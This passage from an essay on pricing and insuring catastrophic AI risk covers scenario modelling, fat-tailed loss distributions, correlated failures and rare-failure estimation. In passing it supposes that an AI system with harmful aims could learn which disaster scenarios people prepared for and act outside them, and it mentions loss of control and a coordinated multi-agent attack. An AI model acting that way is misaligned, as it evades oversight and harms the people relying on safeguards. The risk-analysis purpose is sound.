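Where no similar record exists, experts can describe possible disasters and estimate their probabilities. The US government already asks insurers to do this for terrorism. In one exercise, it asked each company to estimate its losses from a car bomb containing radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues propose a similar process for AI in *Dark Speculation* (2025), in which one group writes detailed scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely and costly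 each one is.

They combine the answers in a compound Poisson model, where disasters of each type arrive at random and each causes a loss of random size. If a type of disaster happens λ times a year on average and causes an average loss of m, with a standard deviation of s, then

expected yearly loss = λm, and variance = λ(m² + s²)

The total expected loss is the sum of each scenario's probability multiplied by its loss. Suppose an underwriter gives one scenario a 1 in 100 chance per year and a loss of $1 billion, and another a 1 in 10,000 chance per year and a loss of $1 trillion. The total expected loss is $110 million a year. If another underwriter thinks the second scenario is ten times as likely, the total rises to about $1 billion, and no data exist to show who is right.

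Carpenter and colleagues give no figures for AI. They prove that an analyst who ignores imagined disasters will underestimate the expected loss, but they measure the error against an estimate that includes those disasters. The proof therefore shows only that leaving out scenarios lowers the total, which would be true even if the scenarios were absurd. They admit that "there is no reality check" for disasters that haven't happened, and rely on underwriters to give far-fetched stories a low probability. They also point out that an AI system with harmful aims might learn which scenarios people had prepared for and do something else.

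This approach can't reveal a fat tail either. The proofs hold only if losses have a finite mean and finite higher moments, which rules out a power law. Carpenter and colleagues correctly say that related models can handle more extreme losses, but someone would still have to choose the tail.

In *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025), Perrier suggests borrowing most of the distribution from an older system. His example is a warehouse that replaces its equipment with AI-driven robots. He assumes that the robots' delays follow the old equipment's distribution with probability 1 − ε, and one with a much fatter tail with probability ε. Experts choose ε and the shape of the fat tail, then revise them as data arrive.

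In Perrier's simulation of a delivery business, each AI component had roughly a 2% chance of an extreme failure. In one version, using AI at every stage reduced the chance of a total cost above 30 units from 17% to 5%, but raised the average cost in the worst 5% of cases from 50 to 63. This illustrates a possible trade-off, but it isn't evidence that AI has a fatter tail, because Perrier built that assumption into the simulation. In a second version, which linked the stages differently, AI also raised the overall average cost.

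A warehouse could quickly correct a bad guess about ε. By the rule of three, 150 runs without an extreme failure would be enough to doubt an ε of 2%. It would take three million such runs to doubt an ε of one in a million.

| Method | What people measure | What they assume or judge |
|---|---|---|
| Rare responses | chance of a harmful response to each test request | real requests resemble the test; the line continues |
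| Cyber claims | number of victims per event | victims reflect cost; the power law continues; AI losses are similar |
| Scenarios | past losses, if there are any | the list of disasters, and the probability and cost of each |
| Borrowed tails | performance of the older system | how often AI fails badly, and how badly |

### When adding policies doesn't help

Insurers need to know how fat the tail is because their business depends on pooling. If losses on different policies are independent and have a finite variance, an insurer's average loss per policy varies only a tenth as much when it has 100 times as many policies. With a fat tail, the total loss depends mostly on the largest claim, which typically grows as n^(1/α) for n policies, so its contribution to the average loss per policy scales as n^(1/α − 1).

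| Tail exponent α | Variation in loss per policy with 100 times as many policies |
|---|---|
| 3 | 10 times smaller |
| 1.5 | 4.6 times smaller |
| 1.2 | 2.2 times smaller |
| 1 | no smaller |
| 0.74 | 5 times larger |

When α is 1 or below, selling more policies no longer reduces the insurer's risk. The insurer can avoid this by capping what each policy pays, but the customer or the victims then bear the rest of the loss.

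A limit on each policy doesn't help if many policies pay out together. If every pair of policies has a correlation of just 1%, the standard deviation of the average loss can't fall below a tenth of that for a single policy, however many the insurer sells. Trout and colleagues consider this a serious problem for AI because so many businesses depend on the same three suppliers. For now, they advise insurers to exclude losses caused by a failure at one of those suppliers.

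They still think insurers could offer billions of dollars of cover for AI agents by 2030, though their lead author works for a company that specialises in AI insurance. Because past claims go out of date so quickly, they want underwriters to set prices partly by testing each system. They suggest covering losses from AI-assisted weapons, the collapse of critical infrastructure or a loss of control through a mutual insurer for AI developers, catastrophe bonds (whose investors lose money if a disaster happens) and government backstops. They warn that a disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover, as they did for terrorism after 11 September 2001. A government backstop could prevent that withdrawal, but taxpayers would then bear a risk that nobody knows how to price.

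### Failures missing from the data

Extrapolation can estimate more extreme cases of a failure that people have already observed, but not a failure whose mechanism is missing from the data. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is an example. Jones and colleagues' method scores one request at a time, so even an exact forecast of every response could have missed the danger of hundreds of agents working together. The cyber claims data ended before anything like it happened. A scenario writer could have imagined the attack, but an underwriter would still have had to guess its probability. The error margins on a fitted tail don't cover this kind of model error.

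Developers could narrow the gap by searching for rare kinds of input. In importance sampling, testers use dangerous inputs far more often than users would, then weight the results to correct for the difference. If such inputs are one in a million real requests but one in ten test requests, each failure they cause counts as 1/100,000 of a failure. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compares this method with extrapolating from a model's internal activations, which might give warning of an output that no test has produced. So far, the comparison covers only the simple case of a model choosing a single token (a word or part of a word). Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately causing severe failures could itself be dangerous.

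Better records of real incidents would also help. Trout and colleagues want companies to disclose severe AI incidents, and propose a system for anonymous, voluntary reports like the one NASA runs for aviation. If those reports included near misses and the size of each loss, researchers could estimate separately how often AI systems fail and how often a failure leads to serious harm. Developers could also publish forecasts of rare failures before releasing a model and compare them with the failures that occur in use.

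A shared list of incidents, sorted by mechanism, would also give a rough estimate of the chance that the next incident will have a new mechanism. By a rule that I. J. Good and Alan Turing devised, that chance is about equal to the share of listed incidents whose mechanism appears only once. If 20 out of 100 incidents each had a mechanism that no other incident shared, the chance would be about 20%. The rule assumes that incidents keep coming from the same process, and it doesn't estimate how much harm the new kind of incident would do.
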